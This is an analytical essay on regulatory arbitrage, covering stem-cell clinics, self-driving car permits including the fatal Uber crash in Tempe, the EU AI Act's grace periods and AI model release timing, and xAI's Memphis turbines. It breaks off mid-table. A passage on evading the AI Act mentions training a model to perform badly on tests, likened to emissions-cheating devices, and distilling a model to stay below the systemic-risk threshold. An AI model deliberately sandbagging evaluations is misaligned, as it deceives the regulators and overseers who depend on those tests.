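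Montana's law was still in place in 2026, but it cannot exempt a clinic from federal drug law. Its requirement that the drugs be made locally may be an attempt to keep them out of interstate commerce, which the FDA regulates. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2014 when it ruled against a Colorado clinic that grew patients' own stem cells, partly because one ingredient had come from another state. The clinic's founders offered the procedure in the Cayman Islands instead. Montana's centres may depend less on the law than on whether the FDA chooses to act. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said in 2025 that people who want experimental treatments should be able to get them.

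### What a lenient site cannot offer

A clinic in Roatán can sell to people willing to fly there and pay $25,000. It cannot supply American pharmacies or expect American insurers to pay, because a drug needs FDA approval to be sold in the United States, wherever it was tested. After Genentech succeeded in making human insulin in 1978, Eli Lilly had to take it through this approval process. Stern reports that it first went on sale in 1983 and came to hold more than 60% of the American insulin market. If Gilbert had succeeded at Porton Down, Biogen would have faced the same process.

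Companies can still do part of the work under lighter rules. Many American biotechnology firms run their first human trials in Australia, where most such trials require only an ethics committee's review and notice to the national regulator. The FDA accepts foreign data if the trial was properly conducted and the agency can check the records, so these firms save time without losing access to their main market. Selling a treatment to customers with no comparison group produces little data that the FDA could use, so it makes most sense for a company that doesn't expect to seek approval soon.

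Supporters of lenient sites argue that a dying patient cannot wait ten years for a trial, and that an informed adult should be free to accept the risk. The argument is strongest for someone like Zhang's patient, who had lost two children and had no legal way to get the treatment in the United States. It is much weaker for healthy people buying a treatment for ageing. Seriously ill Americans can also ask for an unapproved drug through the FDA's expanded access programme. The FDA allows about 99% of these requests, but the manufacturer has to agree to supply the drug, and no state law can force it to.

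The safety objection is partly that patients may be hurt where nobody is checking. In 2016, doctors in Boston described a man who had travelled to China, Argentina and Mexico for stem-cell injections after a stroke. He developed a mass in his spine made of another person's cells and lost the use of his legs. Future patients may also lose out. A clinic that treats hundreds of people without recording the results may never find out whether the treatment works. People who can already buy the treatment also have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

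## Self-driving cars in California, Arizona and Texas

The US federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and each state decides who may operate them on its roads. A company can therefore choose a lenient state for testing its self-driving cars. It can truck them there in a day, which is much easier than moving a biotechnology laboratory. But to sell rides in San Francisco, it has to drive there and follow California's rules, even if other states are more lenient.

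### A week in San Francisco without a permit

California has required a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads since 2014. By December 2016, 20 companies had one and were testing more than 130 vehicles. The permit cost $150, according to Fortune (2017).

Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, its home city, on December 14, 2016, without having applied for a permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered it to stop the same day. Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal* quotes the department's chief counsel, who wrote that the launch would have been permissible if Uber had obtained a permit first.

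On Friday, Uber refused again. Anthony Levandowski, head of the company's self-driving group, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the cars fell outside the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle. That definition covered cars that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring, according to Reuters' *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Uber's cars still needed someone to watch them, so on this reading they were ordinary cars with driver assistance.

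Uber's argument would have exempted nearly every car that qualified for California's standard testing permit, because the permit required a person in the car to control or actively monitor it. Uber was also advertising its cars as "self-driving".

On December 21, after meeting with Uber, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. In a statement reproduced in Etopia News' *California DMV revokes Uber’s driverless cars’ registrations* (2016), the DMV invited Uber to apply for a permit that could take less than 72 hours to issue. The department's director promised to help speed up the application herself. Uber took the cars off the road but declined the offer.

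Uber's self-driving cars left for Arizona by truck on Thursday morning (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had begun inviting the company on Twitter the day before. "California may not want you, but we do," he said in a statement (Galvan, 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*).

The revocation almost certainly caused the cars to leave that week. Uber's reasons for not spending $150 and waiting three days for a permit are less clear. Permit holders had to report their crashes and, once a year, how often the self-driving system had disengaged, which Uber may have wanted to avoid. It may also have hoped to change the rules by defying them, a strategy known as regulatory entrepreneurship. In a post announcing the San Francisco service, Levandowski had described a more fundamental disagreement over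 when companies should be free to operate such cars, and praised Arizona, among other places, as "pro technology".

The move was also smaller than the publicity made it seem. Emails 12 News obtained from the governor's office show that Uber was discussing its Arizona tests in August 2016, four months before the dispute. ABC15 reports that those tests were on public roads and that the governor's office denied keeping them secret.

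Uber also soon returned to California. On March 8, 2017, eleven weeks after the revocation, it received a permit for two Volvos and 48 backup drivers, according to the Associated Press' *Uber self-driving cars to return to California streets* (2017). Automotive Fleet reports that it later tested about 20 cars there. By March 2018, Uber had twice as many in Tempe, a city near Phoenix, where it employed 254 people to ride in them. California had therefore lost 16 cars for eleven weeks and possibly also the larger Tempe operation, though Uber might have built that in Arizona anyway.

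### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when one of Uber's Volvos hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

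| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object that the system expected to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon expected it to travel along the next lane |
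| 1.5 | 44 mph | The system again saw an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The system recognised a bicycle directly in its path, too late to steer around it, and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator began to turn the steering wheel |

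The system detected Herzberg early enough but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as an object that had just appeared. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision, not to make a collision less severe. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. The recorded speeds imply that about 73 feet remained when the pause began. Brakes need a moment to reach full force, so immediate hard braking might not have prevented the collision, but if the car had still hit her, it would have been moving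 much more slowly.

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that she had looked at the phone 23 times in the last three minutes. She had already made the same trip safely 73 times. Investigators found that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

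The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017, it cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. When managers did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban and dismissed nine.

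Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system during self-driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with the braking system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine also contributed to the crash, as did the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight" of testing. A 2015 order by Ducey had let companies test without applying to anyone. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside, so Uber did not have to submit one. The department had no process for checking the statements it received.

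Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Arizona still had no application process when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, and other companies could test there just as Uber had.

### Whether California's permit would have prevented the death

Uber held a California permit on the night of the crash that killed Herzberg, and its whole fleet of that Volvo model used the same self-driving system. After a year under the permit, the company had not removed the system's one-second pause or made it keep the record of a pedestrian's earlier positions. It is therefore doubtful that Herzberg died because Uber escaped California's rules.

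California's conditions, as the NTSB describes them, might not have changed much about what happened in the car, either. The state required companies to test under controlled conditions before using public roads, and to use trained operators who actively monitored the vehicle. Uber already gave its operators three weeks of training and told them not to use their phones. The precautions most likely to have helped were a second operator and regular checks of camera footage, and the NTSB does not list either among California's conditions.

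A permit might still have made Uber more careful. Officials reviewing an application can ask what happens if the operator stops paying attention, and a company that expects to lose its permit after a serious crash has more reason to prevent one. CBS News' *Uber loses self-driving test permit in California* reports that after the crash, California told Uber that any new application would have to address the investigators' findings. Uber let its permit expire that week. California could therefore respond to a death more systematically than Arizona did, though it might not have found the problem beforehand.

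Guidance that Pennsylvania introduced four months after the crash, and that the crash influenced, might have made more difference. The state asked companies testing above 25 mph to use two operators or give a single operator enhanced training. The speed limit where Herzberg died was 45 mph, and a second person watching the road would have had several seconds to see her. However, permits in Pennsylvania were voluntary.

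The NTSB did not claim that either state's approach would have saved her. It warned that no comprehensive study had tested whether state rules make testing safer, and that California's disengagement reports could even make it less safe. A company that wants to report fewer disengagements can set its system to keep driving when it should hand over control. One death is also not enough to show that testing was more dangerous in Arizona than in California, because such crashes are too rare to compare the states without many more miles of driving.

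A later case in San Francisco shows that permits do not prevent every accident, but they do let a state stop a company from operating. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that had all the permits it needed. The Cruise car hit her too and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended the permits, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, including in Texas and Arizona, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

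### Tesla's launch in Austin and the law that followed

Texas had allowed driverless cars without a state permit since 2017 and barred its cities from regulating them. In January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would begin selling driverless rides in Austin in June. He later gave June 22 as the tentative date.

On June 18, seven Democratic Texas legislators asked Tesla to delay its robotaxi launch until September 1, when a new law on driverless vehicles would take effect. Governor Greg Abbott signed the law two days later, and Tesla launched on June 22 as planned. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) describes about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in a front seat. Only invited passengers could ride.

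The new law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025), requires authorization from the Texas DMV to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The applicant states in writing that its cars can:

- obey traffic law and meet federal safety standards
- record data
- come to a safe stop if the system fails

The cars also need registration and insurance, and the company must give the state a plan telling emergency workers how to deal with them. The department must approve any complete application. There is no driving test or fee, and the authorization doesn't expire. The department can suspend it if the cars endanger the public, usually after giving the company time to fix the problem.

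Waiting until September 1, as the legislators asked, would have made little legal difference to Tesla. The law could have taken effect immediately with the votes of two-thirds of each chamber's members, but it received 96 votes in the 150-member House, four too few. Even once the law was in effect, nobody had to comply until 90 days after the state's detailed rules took effect. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the last of those rules took effect on February 27, 2026, so companies did not need authorization until May 28. Tesla could therefore have waited until September 1 and still operated for almost nine months without authorization.

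Tesla also gained no exemption by starting early, because from May 28 every company operating driverless vehicles commercially needed authorization, even if it had started in 2025. The law therefore gave Tesla almost no reason to rush, especially since complying mainly meant submitting a free form.

Engadget's *Texas will require permits for self-driving cars starting in September* suggested that Tesla's first rides might have fallen outside the law anyway, because an employee was in the car. The law could be read that way, since it defines a "human driver" as someone in the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving task, and it counts monitoring the road as part of that task. It is unclear whether a person watching from the passenger seat would qualify. Uber made a similar argument in California, but Texas wrote its exception for human drivers into the law.

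### What set Tesla's date

Tesla's schedule explains the June launch better than the law does. Musk announced in January that the launch would be in June, and the Senate did not vote on the bill until April 30. Tesla might have guessed that a bill was coming, but it would have gained little by launching first.

Competition is a more plausible reason to hurry. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, began carrying Uber's passengers in driverless cars in Austin in March 2025. Musk had also been promising robotaxis for years, and in 2019 he predicted that more than a million would be on the road the following year. Another delay would have disappointed investors whatever the Texas legislature did. It is impossible to know how much each of these mattered without Tesla's internal schedules.

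The law even helped Tesla in one respect, by exempting automated vehicles from Texas's requirement that ride-hailing cars have four doors. Tesla was developing the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with two doors and no steering wheel.

Tesla's later decisions do not suggest that it was racing to beat the May 2026 deadline either. It began running some Austin cars without an employee inside in January 2026, four months before it needed authorization. Authorization was evidently not hard to get. According to the trade site EVMagz, Tesla's robotaxi company appeared on the state's list of authorized operators on May 28, the first day of enforcement.

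Tesla launched the Cybercab in Austin in early September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). CultureMap Austin's *Feds launch probe into Tesla's new steering-wheel-free taxis in Austin* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened an investigation a day after the rides began into whether the car met safety rules. Choosing Texas could not exempt Tesla from federal vehicle standards, which apply in every state. Texas also requires cars to meet those standards for state authorization, but the applicant only has to declare that they do.

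*Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that Tesla had 1,107 Cybercabs on its Texas list by late November, including 285 that appeared in a single day. Riders had logged only 518 of them. Companies add cars to the list themselves, so it can include cars that have not yet carried anyone. The riders' count probably misses some cars that have carried passengers.

### Whether strict permits drove the industry out of California

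After Uber left, the number of permit holders in California rose from 20 in December 2016 to 62 in January 2019, which suggests that the state's rules did not drive companies away. The number of permit holders is only a rough measure of activity, because a permit was cheap and a company could hold one while doing most of its testing elsewhere.

The rules for cars with nobody inside were a bigger obstacle. California did not allow tests of these cars until April 2018, and by January 2019 it had issued only one permit, to Waymo. Waymo is based in California, but it opened its first driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, in October 2020. California did not give it full permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. The state's caution probably explains part of that nearly three-year gap, but Phoenix also has wide streets and dry weather,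 so Waymo might have started there even if the rules had been identical.

The delay did not keep Waymo's cars out of California for good. In November 2025, the company had about 2,500 robotaxis, distributed roughly as follows:

| Area | Waymo robotaxis |
|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1,000 |
| Los Angeles | 700 |
| Phoenix | 500 |
| Austin | 200 |
| Atlanta | 100 |

About two-thirds of Waymo's fleet was in California, which had the strictest permit rules of the three states. Waymo had tested under lighter rules in Arizona, then put most of its cars where it could find more passengers.

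Tesla's services in 2025 show more directly how a permit rule can change what a company offers in a state without keeping it out. When Tesla began offering rides in the Bay Area that July, it put an employee in the driver's seat because it had no California permit for driverless operation. In Austin, the employee sat on the passenger side.

Even Uber chose to launch a new service in California before Texas. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and now uses other companies' cars. In June 2026, it announced that its robotaxi service with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro would start in the Bay Area later that year and reach Houston, its second market, by mid-2027, according to Gil (2026), in *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*.

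The available safety data cannot show which state's approach works better. Waymo's own analysis of 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 found about 80% fewer crashes involving injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Those miles come from California, Arizona and Texas, where Waymo uses much the same technology, so the analysis provides little evidence about the effect of permits.

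Local records are less complete. In June 2026, the city of Austin's online dashboard showed only one collision involving an autonomous vehicle so far that year, and Houston had no dashboard at all, according to ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Companies must report many crashes to the federal government wherever they operate, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. California requires companies testing there to report their mileage, but Texas does not ask for mileage or past crashes in its application.

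## The EU AI Act's start dates and the timing of AI releases

The EU's AI Act exempts several kinds of AI product that go on sale before a set date, whereas Texas gave Tesla no exemption for launching its robotaxis early. The Act became law in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages that run until August 2028. Article 111 sets out which existing products are exempt from each stage, and for how long. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* rewrote part of that article and postponed the Act's strictest duties.

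### Three exemptions in one article

The strictest duties concern high-risk AI systems. Some count as high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Developers of general-purpose AI models, including the language models behind chatbots, have lighter duties. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. Article 111 treats the three groups very differently:

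| Product | Exempt if on sale before | When the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use | 2 December 2027 | After a significant design change, or by 2 August 2030 if meant for public authorities |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| General-purpose AI model | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Generator of synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

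Only the high-risk exemption can last forever. The other two are grace periods, one of two years and one of four months.

Summaries of the law disagree about some of these dates. Article 111 takes its cut-off dates for high-risk systems from Article 113, which sets a separate start date for each kind. The law firm Abreu Advogados (2026), describing the Commission's original proposal, mentions only December 2027. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) gives 31 December 2030 as the deadline for systems used by public authorities, but the Official Journal and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) give 2 August 2030. The mistake may come from Recital 177 of the original Act, which mentions both dates in one sentence but applies the end of 2030 only to parts of certain large EU databases.

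The amendment also made the high-risk exemption easier to obtain. According to its preamble, if a company lawfully sells a single unit before the deadline, every later unit of the same type and model is also exempt, as long as the design stays the same.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that bringing a system into compliance could cost as much as €400,000. Suppose a company would have to pay that much, but could finish its product before the deadline at a cost of €150,000 in overtime and skipped improvements. The exemption for systems released before the deadline is already law, so rushing would save the company €250,000 unless legislators amend it again. The company would gain much less if it had to redesign the product a year later, because it would then have to comply anyway.

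### A hiring system before and after the deadline

If a company makes its first sale of applicant-ranking software to a private employer in November 2027, the software is exempt from the high-risk requirements. The company can sell the same version in 2030 or 2035 without ever meeting them.

If the company first sells the system in January 2028, it must comply before the sale. It has to manage the system's risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, provide for human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment, which tests whether it meets the Act's requirements. Two nearly identical products could therefore compete for years under different rules. The older one would still have to obey data protection law, discrimination law and the AI Act's bans.

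Updates are harder to judge. A "significant" design change ends the exemption, and according to *Recital 177*, this means much the same as a "substantial modification", the term the Act uses for changes that require a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, works through several changes to a hiring system. Applied to the exempt product, its examples suggest the following:

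| Change after 2 December 2027 | Does the exemption end? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on the past year's applications | Unclear, since results may shift between demographic groups |
| New scoring weights and a lower bar for the shortlist | Unclear, although the code stays the same |
| A newer general-purpose model inside the product | Unclear, since accuracy may change a lot |
| Analysing applicants' videos, and using staff records to judge promotions | Probably yes |

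The definition of a substantial modification is hard to apply to exempt systems. It covers changes that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affect the system's compliance or purpose. An exempt system never had an assessment, so there is no record of which changes the provider had planned. An authority could conclude that almost any meaningful update counts, or it could struggle to show that an update affected compliance when the system never had to comply.

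This uncertainty gives the company a reason not to update its product. Installing a newer model could cost up to €400,000 in compliance, on top of the engineering, even if the model would rank applicants more fairly. Truck owners had a similar reason to keep using their exempt engines.

### A longer window for launching early

Before the amendment, high-risk systems were exempt only if they were on sale before a cut-off date of 2 August 2026. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, the amendment delayed both the cut-off date and the start of the duties by 16 months. For systems in regulated products, it delayed the duties by one year, from August 2027 to August 2028, but the cut-off date by two, from August 2026 to August 2028. The maker of a medical AI system first sold in early 2027 would therefore have had to comply from August 2027 under the old text, but may never have to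 under the new one.

Several people warned about this while the amendment was still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares the exemption was a "loophole" and thought it would encourage companies to rush the riskiest systems to market, because those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might remain exempt from it indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that much of the high-risk AI already on sale by then would never have to comply.

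The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), had a similar worry and asked legislators to keep the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the two bodies had already objected in 2021 to exempting existing systems.

Legislators replied that companies could not yet comply sensibly. The technical standards that translate the Act's broad requirements into specific tests were late, and many countries were late in setting up the authorities meant to enforce those requirements. In the preamble to the European Union's amendment, legislators argued that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without good reason. The Commission had first proposed tying the start date to the arrival of the standards, but legislators chose fixed dates, so companies at least know when the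 duties begin.

Late standards are a good reason to postpone the duties, but not a reason to keep exempting systems first sold during the delay once the standards exist. The original Act's stated reason for the exemption was to avoid disrupting the use of systems already in service. That reason is more persuasive for software a hospital has relied on for years than for software its maker rushed out a month before the deadline.

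None of the three critics named a company that was racing. Some companies may decide that the exemption isn't worth much, because large employers could insist on buying a system that has passed an assessment. Any race will be hard to detect, because providers don't have to list exempt systems in the EU's database of high-risk AI. Most products that launched just in time for the exemption therefore won't appear there.

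The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, negotiators agreed on it in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old cut-off date. The postponement could have been a useful test of whether companies were racing, but without a monthly count of high-risk launches, nobody can tell whether they changed their plans.

### Model releases around 2 August 2025

General-purpose models are easier to study because companies announce them publicly. According to a timeline from the think tank FPF (2026), developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If this grace period caused a race, releases should have bunched in July. These were the main releases from four American frontier developers between May and October 2025, leaving out minor updates and specialised versions:

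| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic |
| 10 June | o3-pro | OpenAI |
| 17 June | Gemini 2.5 Pro, full release | Google |
| 9 July | Grok 4 | xAI |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic |
| 5 August | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| 19 September | Grok 4 Fast | xAI |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic |
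| 15 October | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic |

Counting the two Claude 4 models as one release, there were eleven releases in six months, or about 1.8 every 30 days. Two came in the 30 days before the cut-off date, which is close to that average, and three came in the 30 days after it. The releases were clustered, with four in the first week of August and then none for six weeks, but three of those four missed the exemption by less than a week.

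Google's Deep Think would probably have kept the exemption even if Google had released it after the cut-off date, though its release one day before looks suspicious. Google had announced it in May, and it was a slower, more thorough version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a company's further work on the same underlying model as part of that model. Claude Opus 4.1 might also have kept the exemption if released later, provided Anthropic built it from Claude Opus 4.

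The release of OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, is the best evidence against a race. OpenAI had planned to release it in mid-July, early enough to qualify for the grace period. On 11 July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to allow more safety tests, and the model came out three days after the cut-off date. If OpenAI had cared much about the grace period, it would probably have tried harder to finish in time.

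OpenAI had little reason to care about the exemption, which could last two years at most. It replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 after only 14 weeks, and every later model would have to comply, so the company needed compliance staff and procedures whether or not GPT-5 was exempt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also agreed by early August to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, while xAI had accepted only its safety chapter. The Commission could not fine anyone under the Act's rules for these models until August 2026.

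Competition is a more plausible reason for the cluster, since OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day. Some companies may also have waited for the code and the Commission's guidelines, both published in July, before settling their launch plans. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

Eleven releases are too few to rule out a moderate race. If releases came at random at the average rate, there would be about a 4% chance of five or more in any given 30 days, so five in July would have been a reasonable sign of racing. But even if the cut-off date had doubled the rate, the chance of fewer than five would have been about 70%. The legal launch date can also differ from the advertised one. A model is on the EU market once it is first supplied there commercially, even if it is free, and CERRE finds it unclear whether private previews and public trials count.

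The releases around 1 January 2026, when California began requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, look more like a race. The same four companies released six major models in the seven weeks before that date:

- GPT-5.1 on 12 November
- Grok 4.1 on 17 November
- Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November
- Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November
- GPT-5.2 on 11 December
- Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December

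The four companies released nothing comparable until 5 February, when Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a model. But a similar lull had occurred a year earlier, when no such law was about to take effect. OpenAI and Google both introduced major models in early December 2024, and the next comparable release was OpenAI's o3-mini on 31 January. California's main duties fall on the developer however old its models are, so launching in December avoided few of these duties. Altman had also reportedly declared a "code red" at the start of December over competition from Google, which gave OpenAI a more immediate reason to hurry GPT-5.2.

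### Products that reached Europe late

Some companies have responded to EU rules by launching later in Europe than elsewhere, or not at all. The best-known AI examples mostly involve older laws than the AI Act:

| Product | Stated reason | What happened in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its wide release elsewhere |
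| Meta's AI assistant | Data protection | Arrived in March 2025, 18 months after the US launch, with text only |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Unpredictable regulation, mainly of training data | Licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded EU developers |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Digital Markets Act | Arrived in March 2025, five months after the US launch |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods | Digital Markets Act | Arrived in December 2025, three months late |

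The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to let competitors' products work with their own. Apple said in June 2024 that this could force it to weaken its users' privacy and security. There is some evidence that the law was the reason Apple Intelligence came late to iPhones in the EU. The Act's strictest rules covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Apple let Europeans use Apple Intelligence on their Macs from October 2024. The law was still in force when the iPhone version arrived in March 2025, so it evidently did not make the release impossible. The March update also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, and Apple may have preferred to wait for those languages anyway.

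Meta complained about the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" and told reporters in July 2024 that its specific problem was training on Europeans' data under the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act. It still planned to release the model in Britain, whose privacy law is nearly identical, because it found British regulators more predictable. If that was the real reason, Meta was responding more to how regulators applied the law than to its text. Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere built with the restricted Llama models, so the licence mainly affected European developers.

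In most of these cases, EU customers waited between two months and a year and a half. None of the companies gave the AI Act as the main reason, so the delays are weak evidence of how the Act's high-risk rules will affect release dates. But they suggest that a company that cannot avoid a rule by moving may hold back a product until it has worked out how to comply.

### Ways around a market-access rule

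Moving its headquarters does not exempt a company from the AI Act, because the Act regulates access to the EU market. It covers anyone who sells AI systems into that market, as well as foreign companies whose systems produce output that people in the EU use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment left this scope unchanged.

A company could still try to change what it sells, or how it describes it, so that the Act applies less. *Red Teaming AI Policy* catalogues such tactics as "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The paper found little evidence so far of companies doing this under the AI Act, so most of its examples come from other fields. Chrysler, for instance, designed a small car so that American regulators would class it as a light truck and hold it to weaker environmental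 standards.

Some of the tactics would keep a system outside the Act altogether. A recruiter in London could use AI to rank applicants for a job in Paris, then write the shortlist personally and send only that. The recruiter could argue that the French employer was using human judgement, not an AI system's output. A company could also pass the AI's results through rule-based software before they reach Europe. Either tactic might fail, because the Act's preamble says it covers foreign systems partly to prevent such circumvention. No court had ruled on either when the scholars wrote.

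Commercial developers could also exploit the Act's exemptions. The Act does not cover work whose sole purpose is scientific research, so they could label their work as research. The Act also exempts developers of open general-purpose models from some duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". Developers could therefore release a model under an open licence but withhold the documentation or tools that others need to use it.

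A company that must comply with the Act may still be able to qualify for a less regulated category. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer could train a large model and then use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold but performs nearly as well. The developer could also choose tests on which its model looks weak, or train the model to do badly on tests, much as Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that reduced emissions only during testing.

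The maker of the hiring software has simpler options, such as describing the product as a general assistant that happens to be useful to recruiters. CERRE points out that a provider may also declare a system in a high-risk field to be low-risk if it only does preparatory work, such as organising applications before a person assesses them. The provider has to document its reasons, and an authority can overrule it. But recruiters may follow the software's suggestions without much thought, in which case a system declared to be preparatory would in practice be making the decisions.

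Responsibility can also pass to the customer. An employer that adapts a general assistant to rank applicants becomes the provider and takes on most of the duties. The European Union's amendment requires the original developer to help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could avoid this duty by adding a line to its terms of use, even if it expects some customers to ignore that line.

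### Choosing among national sandboxes

The AI Act gives companies one real choice of jurisdiction within the EU, which is where to test new AI systems under supervision. Every member state must set up or join a regulatory sandbox for these tests, and companies can apply to whichever they prefer. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, warns that unequal resources could make some sandboxes less strict than others. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* adds that some states may want a reputation for being "pro-tech" to attract AI businesses.

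Companies have had little opportunity so far to choose a lenient regulatory sandbox. In August 2025, only Spain had a working sandbox, while five other states were building theirs and 16 had announced no plans. Spain had accepted 12 of 44 applicants, including one whose system checks job candidates against an employer's requirements. All states originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up a sandbox, but the amendment extended the deadline by a year.

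A lenient sandbox would also help a company much less than a lenient crypto regulator does, because it grants no licence. A company that completes an AI sandbox receives only a report on what it tested and learned, and still has to show that its system complies. Assessors must take the report into account, which may speed up their work. A company that follows the sandbox's guidance in good faith is also safe from fines under the AI Act, but people harmed by its tests can still sue it, and other laws still apply.

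The amendment lets the EU's AI Office open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models. A central sandbox could give those companies less reason to look for a lenient national one.

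## AI data centres built ahead of permits and local limits

A company can release an AI model on almost any day, but a data centre takes months to build and stays where it is. Planning records and satellite photographs show when a developer applied for permission and when it built, so early building and the choice of site are easier to observe than the timing of a software launch.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

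In 2024, Elon Musk's AI company xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. xAI says the work took 122 days. The local grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so the company brought in portable gas turbines. It had 16 by August 2024 and 35 by March 2025, all without an air permit, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed against xAI over a later plant.

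The Clean Air Act has long required a permit before anyone builds a major source of pollution. For these plants, a major source is one that can emit at least 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, which form smog. The permit requires the best available pollution controls. County health officials in Memphis had accepted that portable turbines needed no permit if they stayed for less than 364 days. In July 2025, after months of protest from residents, the county granted a permit for a smaller set of turbines.

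| Plant | Turbines | Capacity | Air permit |
|---|---|---|---|
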